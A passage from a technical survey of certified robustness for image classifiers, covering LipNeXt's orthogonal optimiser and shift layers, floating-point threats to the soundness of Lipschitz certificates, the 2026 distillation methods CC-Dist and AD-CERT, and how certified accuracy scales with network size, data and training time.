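| + norm-preserving pooling | 48.8% | 37.1% | 18.8% |
| + BRO convolutions (BRONet) | 49.3% | 37.6% | 19.6% |

The loss accounts for 1.3 of the 2.3 points gained at 36/255, and the BRO layers for 0.5. Two million generated images then raised BRONet to 52.3% clean and 40.7% certified accuracy.

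### LipNeXt: an optimiser that keeps weights orthogonal

Cholesky and BRO layers compute an orthogonal matrix from unconstrained parameters while the network trains. In *LipNeXt*, Hu and colleagues store the orthogonal matrix itself and change the optimiser so that each update keeps it orthogonal. The network can then multiply by its weights directly, as an ordinary network does.

The orthogonal matrices of a given size form a curved surface called the orthogonal manifold. An ordinary gradient step moves in a straight line, so it leaves this surface. For example, multiplying a two-dimensional rotation by I + A, where A is the skew-symmetric matrix with off-diagonal entries ±0.1, turns it by roughly 0.1 radians but also stretches it by 0.5%. After 1,000 such updates, the matrix would stretch vectors by a factor of about 145. Multiplying by exp(A) instead turns the matrix by exactly 0.1 radians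 without stretching it.

For an orthogonal matrix X, a loss gradient G and a learning rate η, the basic update has three steps:

1. Remove the part of the gradient that points off the manifold, which leaves R = G − X(XᵀG + GᵀX)/2.
2. Form the skew-symmetric matrix A = −(η/4)(XᵀR − RᵀX).
3. Replace X with X·exp(A).

Since exp(A) is orthogonal, the new X is too. Hu and colleagues combine this update with Adam, a common optimiser that rescales each entry of an update using running averages of past gradients. The rescaled matrix stays skew-symmetric if the averages come from step 2. The paper's pseudocode takes them from step 1 and omits the conversion in step 2, so anyone reimplementing the method has to restore that conversion.

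The exponential of A is an infinite series, I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …, which is slow to compute accurately for a large matrix. But large networks need small learning rates, around 0.001, which keep A small. Hu and colleagues therefore choose how many terms to keep based on the Frobenius norm of A, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

| Frobenius norm of A | What replaces exp(A) |
|---|---|
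| Below 0.05 | I + A + A²/2 |
| 0.05 to below 0.25 | the same, plus A³/6 |
| 0.25 to below 1 | the same, plus A³/6 and A⁴/24 |
| 1 or more | the full exponential |

They chose these thresholds by experiment and report that the method adds at most five matrix multiplications to an update. Because the series is truncated, its result is not exactly orthogonal. With the shortest version, a step can stretch a vector by up to two parts in ten million, and these errors accumulate. The optimiser therefore replaces X with the nearest orthogonal matrix at the end of every epoch. It factors X into UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ contains the stretching factors, and keeps only UVᵀ. This factorization is slow, but the added time is acceptable when it runs only once per epoch.

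A second stabilising step, adapted from the Lookahead optimiser, averages the weights over time. Every few updates, the optimiser returns to an earlier X and applies half of the total update since then. The ordinary average of two orthogonal matrices would not be orthogonal, so the method adds up the skew-symmetric updates, halves the sum and applies its exponential. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at 36/255 was 73.2% with both stabilising steps, 72.3% without the correction at the end of each epoch and 72.4% without the averaging.

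### Shifts in place of convolutions

This kind of update works on matrices, but Brau and colleagues know of no equivalent that acts directly on a convolution kernel and keeps the convolution 1-Lipschitz. Hu and colleagues avoid the problem by not using learned convolutions.

They start from depthwise convolutions, which apply a separate small filter to each channel, and ask which of them preserve norms. They prove that, with a step of one pixel and edges that wrap around, only filters with a single non-zero weight of 1 or −1 preserve norms. Such a filter only shifts the image and possibly reverses its sign.

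The published proof wrongly assumes that an inequality holds with equality. The claim is false if the filter is as wide as the image. On a ring of three pixels, for example, the filter (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) also preserves every norm. For filters much smaller than the image, the claim holds, by a simpler argument. A norm-preserving filter must be perpendicular to every shifted copy of itself. If a one-dimensional filter had two or more non-zero weights, one could shift a copy until its first non-zero weight lined up with the last one of the original. Only those two weights would overlap, and their product is not zero, so the two copies would not be perpendicular. The same reasoning works in two dimensions, so the theorem justifies the design for small filters.

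A LipNeXt block adds a learned position code p to its input X, multiplies the channels at each position by an orthogonal matrix R, shifts some of them, and multiplies by Rᵀ to undo the first multiplication. A second orthogonal matrix M, a bias b and an activation σ follow:

output = σ(M·Rᵀ·shift(R(X + p)) + b).

The shift moves a quarter of the channels by one position, one-sixteenth in each of the four directions, and leaves the rest in place. Because R is learned, training determines which combinations of channels each block moves.

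On CIFAR-10, the 256-million-parameter network certified 73.2% of images with this arrangement, 67.4% when every channel moved and 53.6% with no shifts. Hu and colleagues suggest that moving every channel destroys positional information, which the position code also helps to provide. Filling the edges with zeros marks the border but discards values, whereas wrapping preserves the norm but hides the border. With wrapping, the network certified 73.2% with the position code and 72.1% without it. With zero filling, it certified 72.6% with the code and 72.4% without it.

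The activation, β-Abs, takes the absolute value of a fixed share β of the channels and leaves the others unchanged. With β = 0.5, it can reproduce MinMax, which sorts channels in pairs, when placed between orthogonal matrices. For the pair (1, 3), rotating by 45 degrees gives (−2, 4)/√2, taking the absolute value gives (2, 4)/√2, and rotating back gives the sorted pair (3, 1). The default, β = 0.75, gave half a point higher certified accuracy than MinMax on CIFAR-10.

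After the last block, the network replaces each channel's grid of values with its L2 norm, a 1-Lipschitz operation, and then classifies the image. LipNeXt has no large dense layers at the end, so nearly all its parameters are in R and M. With 32 blocks and 5,792 channels, these matrices contain 2.1 billion numbers.

### Results without generated images

Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt with EMMA, the loss from LiResNet. The table gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy at 36/255, for networks trained only on real images.

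| Dataset | BRONet, 68–75 million parameters | LipNeXt, 64 million | LipNeXt, 256 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.6% / 70.6% | 81.5% / 71.2% | 85.0% / 73.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 54.3% / 40.2% | 53.3% / 41.3% | 57.4% / 44.1% |
| TinyImageNet | 41.2% / 29.0% | 42.5% / 32.0% | 45.5% / 35.0% |

The smaller LipNeXt has slightly fewer parameters than BRONet and certified between 0.6 and 3.0 points more. On TinyImageNet, the larger LipNeXt gained 6.0 points over BRONet but 4.4 over the best earlier result, the 30.6% that the large LiResNet certified in its original paper. *LipNeXt* lists only 26.2% for LiResNet.

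On CIFAR-10, LipNeXt also leads at radius 72/255, with 59.2% certified accuracy against 57.2% for BRONet. At 108/255, however, AOL certified 49.0% and SLL 47.1%, while the better LipNeXt network certified 45.9%. AOL and SLL both had clean accuracy eight to ten points lower than LipNeXt's. Hu and colleagues mention only AOL as an exception. Their tables also show that Lipschitz networks had already reached a billion parameters. An SLL network with 1.1 billion had certified 23.2% on TinyImageNet, almost nine points less than LipNeXt did with 64 million.

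On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for the two customary radii. The next table again gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Radius 1 | Radius 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 18.8% / 14.2% | 45.6% / 35.0% |
| LiResNet with Cholesky layers | 83 million | Yes | – | 49.0% / 38.3% |
| BRONet | 86 million | No | – | 49.3% / 37.6% |
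| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | – | 52.3% / 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 40.2% / 21.1% | 55.9% / 40.3% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 41.0% / 22.4% | 57.0% / 41.2% |

The parameter count for LiResNet comes from *LipNeXt*; the original paper gave its ImageNet network 86 million.

At radius 1, the 2-billion-parameter network certified 8.2 points more than LiResNet and more than doubled its clean accuracy. This is a large improvement, but LiResNet dates from 2023, and the comparison has no results at that radius for the two intermediate designs. At 36/255, the network certified 3.6 points more than BRONet trained without generated images, and half a point more than BRONet trained with them, while using more than 20 times as many parameters. Half a point is about 250 of the 50,000 validation images, and a difference of that size between single training runs is weak evidence that one network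 is more robust. The 4.7-point difference in clean accuracy is more substantial. LipNeXt might also gain from generated images on ImageNet, as it did on the CIFAR datasets, but Hu and colleagues report no such run.

The gain in speed is clearer. On eight H100 graphics cards, an epoch took 8.9 minutes for LipNeXt with a billion parameters and 10.5 minutes for BRONet with 86 million. Much of the speedup comes from the number format. LipNeXt trains in bfloat16, which stores each number in 16 bits and runs fast on current hardware. LiResNet sometimes overflowed in that format and had to use 32 bits. BRONet's Fourier transforms need complex numbers, for which mainstream software has no equally compact format.

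### Comparison with randomized smoothing

On ImageNet at radius 1, randomized smoothing still does better than LipNeXt. ACES, the combined smoothing system from 2022, had 80.0% clean and 28.2% certified accuracy. LipNeXt is 39 points behind in clean accuracy and 5.8 in certified accuracy. More recent smoothing systems may be further ahead, since some remove the added noise with a diffusion model before classifying the image.

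The appendix to *LipNeXt* compares the two approaches only in words. Smoothing has a small chance of issuing a false certificate, which Hu and colleagues consider unacceptable where security depends on the guarantee. Lowering that chance takes even more forward passes. Certification with smoothing is so slow that most studies test no more than 1,000 images. With 500 images, 1% of the ImageNet validation set, a score near 28% has a standard error of about two percentage points.

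Slow certification is a serious drawback for any system that has to respond quickly. Smoothing certificates can also be false, at a stated error rate, but this favours LipNeXt only if its own certificates are free of error. They may not be, because Lipschitz certificates rest on a theorem about real numbers, which a computer can only approximate.

### When a Lipschitz certificate is false

Power iteration inflates certified radii if it stops too early, and in the worst case it never finds the direction that a matrix stretches most. If a matrix multiplies one coordinate by 3 and the other by 1, and the iteration starts exactly along the second coordinate, every estimate is 1 and every radius is three times too large. A random start makes this very unlikely, but stopping early can still leave small errors, which multiply across layers. An underestimate of 1% in each of 12 layers inflates the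 radius by 13%.

Such problems have occurred in published code. According to Brau and colleagues, Tobler and others wrote a certifier for GloRo-style networks with a machine-checked proof of correctness, and found exploitable flaws in GloRo's reference implementation. In one demonstration, the reference implementation certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at ℓ2 radius 1.58, but there were more adversarial examples within that radius than the certificates allowed.

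Layers that are orthogonal by design can fail too. Prach and colleagues left the ECO method out of their main comparison because its published code did not produce 1-Lipschitz layers in their network. The layers increased the variance of a batch of activations, which a 1-Lipschitz layer cannot do. Lai and colleagues found that LOT's Newton iterations could lose orthogonality even in 64-bit arithmetic, for example with a standard random initialization. SOC's layers are only approximately orthogonal because it cuts off its exponential series, after 5 terms in training and 12 in testing in the version that Prach and colleagues describe.

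The same concern applies to LipNeXt on a larger scale. Brau and colleagues point out that because it uses reduced precision, its Lipschitz constant depends on the arithmetic of the whole training process. Rounding a number to bfloat16 can change it by up to 0.4%, so an orthogonal matrix is no longer exactly orthogonal after rounding. If the matrix is stored in 16 bits after the correction at the end of each epoch, rounding reintroduces the error. Each block multiplies by R, Rᵀ and M. If rounding left each of these matrices with a largest stretching factor of 1.001, the 96 multiplications in 32 blocks would raise the bound on the Lipschitz constant by about 10%. Hu and colleagues do not report the stretching factors of their trained matrices or the precision they used for certification.

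### What a sound certificate would need

The first requirement is an upper bound on each layer's Lipschitz constant, computed from the final stored weights. Brau and colleagues recommend Gram iteration, which works on the whole matrix, whereas power iteration follows a single vector. Gram iteration repeatedly replaces a matrix W with WᵀW, which squares the stretching factors, and takes the corresponding root of the Frobenius norm as the bound. For stretching factors of 3 and 1, the successive bounds are 3.162, 3.009 and 3.0001. Each is at least the true value of 3, so the iteration can safely stop at any point, provided the program rounds its results upwards.

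The certificate also has to allow for rounding in the class scores, both at the original image and at every perturbed image it covers. A 1-Lipschitz network needs a margin of 0.2 to be certified at 36/255. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart, so if the scores were in that range and format, rounding alone could change a margin by almost a third of the amount required. Certifying the network in 32 or 64 bits would make this error much smaller, but the guarantee would then apply to the network in that precision, and a deployed 16-bit version would need its own error bound. The program that performs these steps also has to be correct, and the proof by Tobler and others addresses that requirement.

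These corrections would probably not change the broad results, but they could change the order of models with similar scores. BRONet's certified accuracy on ImageNet falls by 9.7 points when the radius doubles from 36/255 to 72/255. At that rate, a 10% error in the Lipschitz constant would change certified accuracy by about one point, twice the difference between the 2-billion-parameter LipNeXt and BRONet with generated images.

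## 2026: distillation from adversarially trained teachers

While Lipschitz networks grew to billions of parameters, the best interval-trained networks for ℓ∞ perturbations still used CNN7. In 2026, two papers raised CNN7's accuracy without enlarging it. Both trained it to imitate a teacher network that had been trained only on adversarial examples.

In knowledge distillation, one network, the student, learns to reproduce what a trained network, the teacher, computes for each training image. The student can match the teacher's class probabilities, known as soft labels. If a teacher rates an image 80% cat, 15% dog and 5% lorry, the student also learns that this cat looks more like a dog than a lorry. The student can instead match the teacher's features, which are the values that enter the last layer.

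An adversarially trained teacher is more accurate than a certifiable network, even under attack, but verifiers can prove almost nothing about such teachers on CIFAR-10. A student might learn similar outputs with different weights, while an interval term in its loss keeps its bounds tight enough to verify.

The verifier checks only the trained student, so a bad teacher can lower the student's accuracy but cannot make a certificate false.

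### Earlier work on transferring robustness

Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019) found in *Adversarially Robust Distillation* that a student could inherit much of a teacher's robustness even if it imitated the teacher only on clean images. Their method, which also trains the student on attacked images, produced students that resisted attacks better than adversarially trained networks of the same architecture. *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?* (2021), however, found that ordinary distillation does not preserve robustness, and proposes aligning the student's input gradients with the teacher's.

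Neither method produces certificates. *Accelerating Certified Robustness Training via Knowledge Transfer* (Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati, 2022) used distillation for randomized smoothing, which gives probabilistic certificates. The student and a teacher already trained for smoothing receive the same noisy copies of the training images, and the student learns to match the teacher's class probabilities.

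The aim of distillation was to save time. On CIFAR-10, training three networks directly with a leading smoothing method took 96 hours, while distilling them from an existing teacher took under 12. The students' average certified radii ranged from 0.554 to 0.564, slightly better than the 0.516 to 0.551 from direct training.

On ImageNet, the student was no better than its teacher. A ResNet18 teacher and the larger ResNet50 that learned from it both had an average certified radius of 0.684, while a ResNet50 trained directly reached 0.820. The student's loss measured only how closely it matched the teacher, so its extra capacity brought no benefit. Vaishnavi and colleagues also tried a teacher trained with CROWN-IBP, whose average radius under smoothing was only 0.064, and its student reached 0.065.

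Unlike earlier methods, the 2026 methods do not need a teacher with certificates, and their student loss includes an interval term that uses the true labels. The student can therefore become far more certifiable than its teacher.

### CC-Dist: matching features in the worst case

De Palma published CC-Dist in February 2026. It adds a distillation term to CC-IBP, the loss that mixes margins under attack with interval bounds on those margins. Let h(x) be the student's features for an image x and t the teacher's features for the same clean image. The ideal term would be the largest squared distance that any allowed perturbation can create:

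R = max ‖h(x′) − t‖² over all x′ within ε of x.

Computing this maximum exactly is intractable, as it is for the worst-case classification loss, but the same two tools bound it. An attack finds a perturbed image x_adv, and the distance ‖h(x_adv) − t‖² is a lower bound on R. Interval bound propagation gives a range [lᵢ, uᵢ] for each student feature, and the end of the range farther from the teacher's value gives an upper bound:

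R ≤ Σ max((lᵢ − tᵢ)², (uᵢ − tᵢ)²).

CC-Dist uses a value between the attack bound and the interval bound. It moves both ends of each interval towards the student's feature under attack, keeping a fraction α of the original distance, and then applies the upper-bound formula to the shortened interval. Setting α to 0 gives the attack bound, and 1 gives the interval bound.

Suppose the teacher's value for one feature is 2, the student's value under attack is 1, and the student's interval is [0, 5]. The attack bound is then 1 and the interval bound is 9. With α = 0.1, the interval shrinks to [0.9, 1.4]. Its farther end is 1.1 from the teacher's value, so the term is 1.1² = 1.21.

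De Palma uses the same α here as in the CC-IBP part of the loss. The last layer is affine, so one can calculate the mixed margins in CC-IBP directly from the shortened feature intervals. Both parts of the loss therefore act on the same quantities. The distillation term has a weight of 5/w, where w is the number of features, so the term equals five times the average squared gap per feature.

The table shows averages over six training runs with each loss. Each cell gives clean accuracy, accuracy under AutoAttack and certified accuracy, in that order.

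| Dataset and radius | CC-IBP | CC-Dist | Gain in certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.8% / 69.0% / 63.5% | 81.6% / 70.6% / 64.4% | 0.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.1% / 36.1% / 34.9% | 55.2% / 36.4% / 35.1% | 0.2 points |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.3% / 30.0% / 26.5% | 43.9% / 32.3% / 27.6% | 1.2 points |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 26.4% / 16.8% / 13.6% | 28.6% / 18.4% / 14.1% | 0.6 points |

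Repeated runs, which are rare in this literature, make these gains more credible than most. The 95% confidence intervals for certified accuracy overlap only on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. On ImageNet64, the improvement amounts to about 280 of the 50,000 validation images.

At the smaller radii, clean accuracy and accuracy under attack rose by more than certified accuracy. On TinyImageNet, the gap between accuracy under AutoAttack and certified accuracy widened from 3.6 to 4.7 points, and on ImageNet64 from 3.2 to 4.2. A student that resembles its teacher more closely also seems harder to verify. The estimated verification time on ImageNet64 rose from nine days to fourteen, and training took about 40% longer, mostly because of the teacher.

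Distillation also improved other mixed losses. De Palma adapted the distillation term to SABR, MTL-IBP and IBP-R and trained four networks with each. On TinyImageNet, clean accuracy rose by 2.7 to 3.1 points and certified accuracy by 0.9 to 1.1, though the confidence intervals for certified accuracy overlapped for every loss except MTL-IBP. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, distillation did not raise certified accuracy for SABR or MTL-IBP.

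### AD-CERT: soft labels in place of the attack loss

Matteo Melis and others introduced AD-CERT in June 2026, in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. It has the same structure as MTL-IBP, but the teacher's class probabilities replace the true label in the attack part:

L = (1 − α)·KL(T(x) ‖ S(x_adv)) + α·L_IBP.

T(x) contains the teacher's probabilities for the clean image, and S(x_adv) the student's for an image attacked to fool the student. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the second set of probabilities is from the first:

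KL(T ‖ S) = Σ Tᵢ·log(Tᵢ/Sᵢ).

It is zero when the two sets are identical and positive otherwise. Unlike CC-Dist, AD-CERT does not use the teacher in its interval term, which is the ordinary one with the true label.

Soft labels also change what the attack part asks of the student. With ordinary labels, the cross-entropy loss falls towards zero as the correct class's margin grows but never reaches it, so training always rewards a larger margin. With soft labels, the gradient for class i's score is Sᵢ − Tᵢ, which vanishes once the probabilities agree. That happens when the gap between the scores of any two classes i and j equals

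log(Tᵢ/Tⱼ).

For the teacher that rates an image 80% cat, 15% dog and 5% lorry, the student's target margins for "cat" are log(0.80/0.15) = 1.67 over "dog" and log(0.80/0.05) = 2.77 over "lorry". If the student's margins on the attacked image exceed these targets, the KL term reduces them.

Melis and colleagues suggest that finite targets make the loss smoother and easier to combine with interval bounds, but none of their experiments isolates this effect. Softening the true labels by a fixed amount would also give finite targets without a teacher, so comparing against that loss would show how much the teacher adds. The interval term still rewards larger margins without limit.

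### What the student needs from the teacher

Both papers varied the teacher and the inputs on which the student imitates it. Melis and colleagues first removed the interval term and trained students on CIFAR-10 by distillation alone. The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Network | 2/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained teacher | 88.7% / 72.4% | 79.0% / 42.5% |
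| Student matching probabilities on clean images | 89.9% / 30.7% | 81.3% / 0.5% |
| Student matching probabilities on attacked images | 88.6% / 73.6% | 77.1% / 41.6% |

Matching the teacher on clean images alone reduced accuracy under attack by over 41 points at both radii. Agreement on a clean image does not constrain the student's output on nearby images, so the student could become an ordinary, fragile classifier. This result supports the 2021 paper on distillation over the more optimistic finding of Goldblum and colleagues, although their teachers and architectures were different.

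Distillation needs only clean images when another part of the loss already trains for robustness. De Palma tested a version of CC-Dist that compares student and teacher features only on clean images. At 2/255, it reached 81.5% clean and 64.5% certified accuracy in a single run, almost the same as the full method's 81.6% and 64.6%. The CC-IBP part of the loss still trained the student on attacks and intervals, so the distillation term only had to improve the student's features.

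Those features have to come from a robust teacher. When De Palma used a teacher trained only on clean images, the student's clean accuracy was almost unchanged at 81.5%, but its certified accuracy fell from 64.6% to 62.5%, one percentage point below CC-IBP with no teacher. The lower distillation weight in this experiment (2/w instead of 5/w) may account for some of the difference.

AD-CERT depended less on the teacher's robustness. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, certified accuracy was 35.9% with a robust teacher and 35.4% with an ordinary one, compared with 34.8% for CC-IBP in the same software. If the ordinary teacher's 0.6-point gain over CC-IBP is real, soft labels help even when the teacher isn't robust, which would fit the argument about finite targets. But these results are weak evidence because they come from single runs at a radius where distillation has little effect.

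In both methods, the student also did better when the teacher received the clean image. Giving the teacher the attacked image instead lowered certified accuracy by about half a point for CC-Dist at both radii and by 0.8 points for AD-CERT at 8/255. Even a robust teacher makes more mistakes on attacked images, and the student learns to imitate those mistakes.

### Features or probabilities

The two papers differ on what the student should match. When De Palma replaced the feature term with a KL term on class scores, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 fell from 64.6% to 63.7%. Melis and colleagues found that their probability-based loss certified more images than CC-Dist on every benchmark they tried. These experiments are not equivalent, because De Palma added the KL term to a complete CC-IBP loss and applied it to margins already mixed with interval bounds, while AD-CERT applies it to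 the attacked image and removes the ordinary attack loss.

Each group also tuned its own method more thoroughly than the alternative. The next table shows how much this tuning affects results on TinyImageNet at 1/255. Melis and colleagues evaluated AD-CERT and their reimplementation of CC-Dist in CTBENCH's library. The MTL-IBP result comes from the original benchmark.

| Method | Clean | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
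|---|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP, CTBENCH | 35.97% | – | 27.73% |
| CC-Dist, original code | 43.78% | 32.30% | 27.88% |
| CC-Dist, reimplemented | 43.79% | 32.66% | 23.57% |
| AD-CERT, before tuning one weight | 41.38% | 30.68% | 27.68% |
| AD-CERT, after tuning it | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

The two versions of CC-Dist have nearly identical clean accuracy and accuracy under attack, but the reimplementation's certified accuracy is 4.3 points lower. The reimplementation seems about as robust as the original but much harder to verify. Melis and colleagues say the teacher is the main remaining difference between the setups and acknowledge that more tuning might narrow the gap. The teacher is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because in their own tests on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, four differently trained teachers changed CC-Dist's certified accuracy by only 1.1 points.

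Another possible cause is the weighting between the robust loss and an ordinary loss on clean images, which they had not yet tuned. They trained the reimplemented CC-Dist with a weight of 0.7 on the robust loss, whereas De Palma drops the ordinary loss after the first epoch. But on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, they gave the robust loss full weight and CC-Dist certified only 59.8% instead of 64.6%. The verifiers and time limits also differed, so the cause remains unclear.

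Raising the same weight from 0.7 to 0.9 added half a point of certified accuracy, without which AD-CERT would rank below both CC-Dist and MTL-IBP. Neither AD-CERT nor CC-Dist is clearly better on TinyImageNet. AD-CERT leads by 0.31 points of certified accuracy, or 31 of 10,000 images, and leaves a smaller gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy, but CC-Dist has 3.7 points more clean accuracy.

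Distillation's advantage over MTL-IBP is easier to see at equal clean accuracy. De Palma's retuned MTL-IBP networks averaged 41.2% clean and 26.4% certified accuracy. Before its final tuning, AD-CERT had almost the same clean accuracy, and its certified accuracy was 1.3 points higher, about as much as CC-Dist gained over CC-IBP. The similar gains in the two papers are better evidence for distillation than either paper's ranking.

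On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, AD-CERT averaged 35.8% certified accuracy over three runs, compared with 35.1% for MTL-IBP and 34.7% for the reimplemented CC-Dist. MTL-IBP's results varied by 0.9 points, more than the 0.7-point gap between it and AD-CERT. All three are well below the 40.4% that the 1-Lipschitz SortNet had certified without generated images.

### Teachers larger than CNN7

Distillation usually transfers accuracy from a large network to a small one, but in the main experiments of both papers the teacher and student share the CNN7 architecture. The teacher is more accurate only because it was not trained to be verifiable. The table lists clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack, for the teachers and their CC-Dist students from a single run.

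| Dataset and radius | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.2% / 73.3% | 81.6% / 70.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 78.2% / 41.6% | 55.1% / 36.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 47.2% / 34.2% | 43.8% / 32.3% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 40.3% / 25.3% | 28.2% / 17.9% |

The TinyImageNet student already reaches 93% of its teacher's clean accuracy and 95% of the teacher's accuracy under attack, so it can gain little more from this teacher, though a better one might help. On ImageNet64, the student reaches only about 70% of its teacher's accuracy on either measure. The limit there is more likely the student, which cannot yet match even a teacher of its own size while keeping its intervals tight.

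De Palma tried a larger teacher, a PreActResNet18, in one preliminary experiment on TinyImageNet. It had higher accuracy than the CNN7 teacher, both clean (50.9% versus 47.2%) and under PGD (40.0% versus 36.1%). However, its student had lower clean accuracy than the CNN7 teacher's student (43.0% versus 44.1%) and lower certified accuracy (26.1% versus 27.4%), roughly matching the certified accuracy of CC-IBP without a teacher.

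Larger teachers could still help despite this result. De Palma trained the PreActResNet18 teacher for 30 epochs and the CNN7 teacher for 100, and he thinks longer training might help. Feature matching may also work better between networks of the same design, because the student has to reproduce each of the teacher's internal values. He had to move a pooling layer in the PreActResNet18 to make its features comparable with CNN7's.

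AD-CERT would avoid that difficulty because it needs only class probabilities, which any classifier for the same classes can supply. Melis and colleagues did not try a larger teacher or report results on ImageNet64, where an adversarially trained CNN7 reaches only 40% clean accuracy. De Palma also proposes distillation for Lipschitz networks, but neither paper tests it.

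## Measured gains from capacity, data and compute

Distillation improved CNN7 without enlarging it. Researchers have measured how much Lipschitz networks gain from larger size, more data and longer training. The gain from each depends on the other two, so no single figure describes the effect of doubling any one of them.

### Doubling the parameters

Hu and colleagues trained 12 LipNeXt networks of different depths and widths on a random subset of 400 ImageNet classes and certified them at ℓ2 radius 1. Each block contains two square matrices, so the parameter count grows linearly with depth and quadratically with width. The table arranges the networks by approximate size. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy.

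| Parameters | 8 blocks | 16 blocks | 32 blocks | 64 blocks | 128 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million | 30.7% / 22.4% | – | 40.5% / 22.9% | – | – |
| 128 million | – | 43.5% / 24.7% | 43.5% / 24.5% | – | – |
| 256 million | – | – | 45.8% / 26.2% | – | – |
| 512 million | – | – | 48.5% / 28.2% | 47.0% / 26.9% | – |
| 1 billion | 49.5% / 28.6% | 50.4% / 29.2% | 51.7% / 30.0% | 51.2% / 29.6% | 50.1% / 28.9% or 47.5% / 26.8% |

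Networks with 32 blocks are widened from 1,024 to 4,096 channels in four steps, each doubling the number of parameters. Certified accuracy rises by 1.6 to 2.0 points per step, with no sign of slowing. At every size, 56% to 58% of correct answers are certified, so the gains come from classifying more images correctly.

Each result comes from a single run. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so 400 classes give 20,000 images and a standard error of about 0.3 points. Changing the random seed may have a larger effect, which Altstidl and colleagues put at 0.5 to 1 point on CIFAR-10. The size of any one step is therefore uncertain, but the total rise of 7.1 points is far too large to be noise.

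The results for depth are less clear. At a fixed width of 2,048 channels, certified accuracy is 22.4%, 24.7%, 26.2% and 26.9% with 8, 16, 32 and 64 blocks. For 128 blocks, the paper reports 26.8% in one table and 28.9% in another, and does not explain the difference. The lower figure would mean that the last doubling of depth added nothing, while the higher would mean that it added 2.0 points, as much as the largest gain from doubling the width.

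With either figure, 32 blocks is the best depth at a billion parameters. Varying the depth from 8 to 64 blocks at that size changes certified accuracy by only 1.4 points, less than doubling the network's size does. Interval training gained less from size, since doubling CNN7's width, which roughly quadruples the weights in most layers, never added more than 1.2 points.

On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, going from one to two billion parameters raised certified accuracy by 1.3 points at radius 1 and 0.9 points at radius 36/255. At radius 1, this is a relative increase of 6%, compared with 6% to 8% per doubling on the 400-class subset. The gain in points is smaller than on the subset, but it starts from a lower accuracy, so it is not evidence that the gains are slowing.

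### Doubling the training time

The next table gives training times on eight H100 graphics cards and certified accuracy on ImageNet at 36/255 for networks trained without generated images. Hu and colleagues trained the largest network on 16 cards and converted its training time to the equivalent for eight.

| Network | Parameters | Minutes per epoch | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 5.3 | 35.0% |
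| BRONet | 86 million | 10.5 | 37.6% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 8.9 | 40.3% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 17.8 | 41.2% |

Doubling LipNeXt's parameters doubles its training time. If training lasts 400 epochs, as it did for LiResNet, gaining the last 0.9 points takes an extra 59 hours on eight cards.

Another way to use more compute is to train the same network for longer. Altstidl and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 at 36/255, with and without generated images. Each result with generated images is the best from three sizes of generated set.

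| Network | Training images | Original length | Doubled | Tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOT, large | Real only | 64.5% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| LOT, large | Real and generated | 67.6% | 68.7% | 69.1% |
| LiResNet, large | Real only | 65.1% | 65.2% | 65.2% |
| LiResNet, large | Real and generated | 67.1% | 67.7% | 68.1% |

Doubling the training length added 1.1 and 0.6 points with generated images, but training for longer had no effect with real images only. Altstidl and colleagues report that training length had the most consistent effect of any setting once generated images were available. Their configurations took about 5,000 GPU hours in total.

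### When a larger network certifies less

Data also determines how much a larger network helps. The table shows LipNeXt's results on CIFAR-10. Those in the last two rows use the generated images from the *Recipe* paper.

| Parameters | Training images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million | Real only | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| 256 million | Real only | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
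| 256 million | Real and generated | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| 512 million | Real and generated | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

On real images, quadrupling the parameters raised clean accuracy by 3.5 points and certified accuracy at radius 36/255 by 2.0 points, but it lowered certified accuracy by 0.4 points at 72/255 and 2.6 points at 108/255. With generated images, doubling the parameters again raised certified accuracy at every radius.

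Hu and colleagues attribute the losses to robust overfitting, a term from adversarial training. There, accuracy under attack often peaks on test images and then declines with further training, even as it keeps improving on the training images. Ordinary accuracy may still rise during the decline. The network becomes robust around its training images, but this robustness does not carry over to new ones. Hu and colleagues apply the term to the effect of increasing network size rather than training time.

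The gains from generated images support Hu and colleagues' explanation that the larger network overfits. Adding these images raised the 256-million-parameter network's results by 6.0 points at 36/255, 9.2 at 72/255 and 11.6 at 108/255, so the gain was largest where the larger network had lost the most. But Hu and colleagues do not report accuracy on training images, which would show overfitting directly. The larger network may also have given up large margins on some images to classify others correctly, the opposite of what happened with AOL and SLL.

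In adversarial training, more generated images reduce overfitting, as measured by the gap between a network's best epoch and its last one. Altstidl and colleagues saw no such effect in certified training.

### Underfitting and overfitting

Two years before LipNeXt, Hu and colleagues blamed underfitting instead. In the *Recipe* paper, they trained LiResNet on real and generated images. Adding eight dense layers raised its certified accuracy from 70.0% to 73.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 41.5% to 43.6% on CIFAR-100. Another eight added only 0.3 and 0.4 points.

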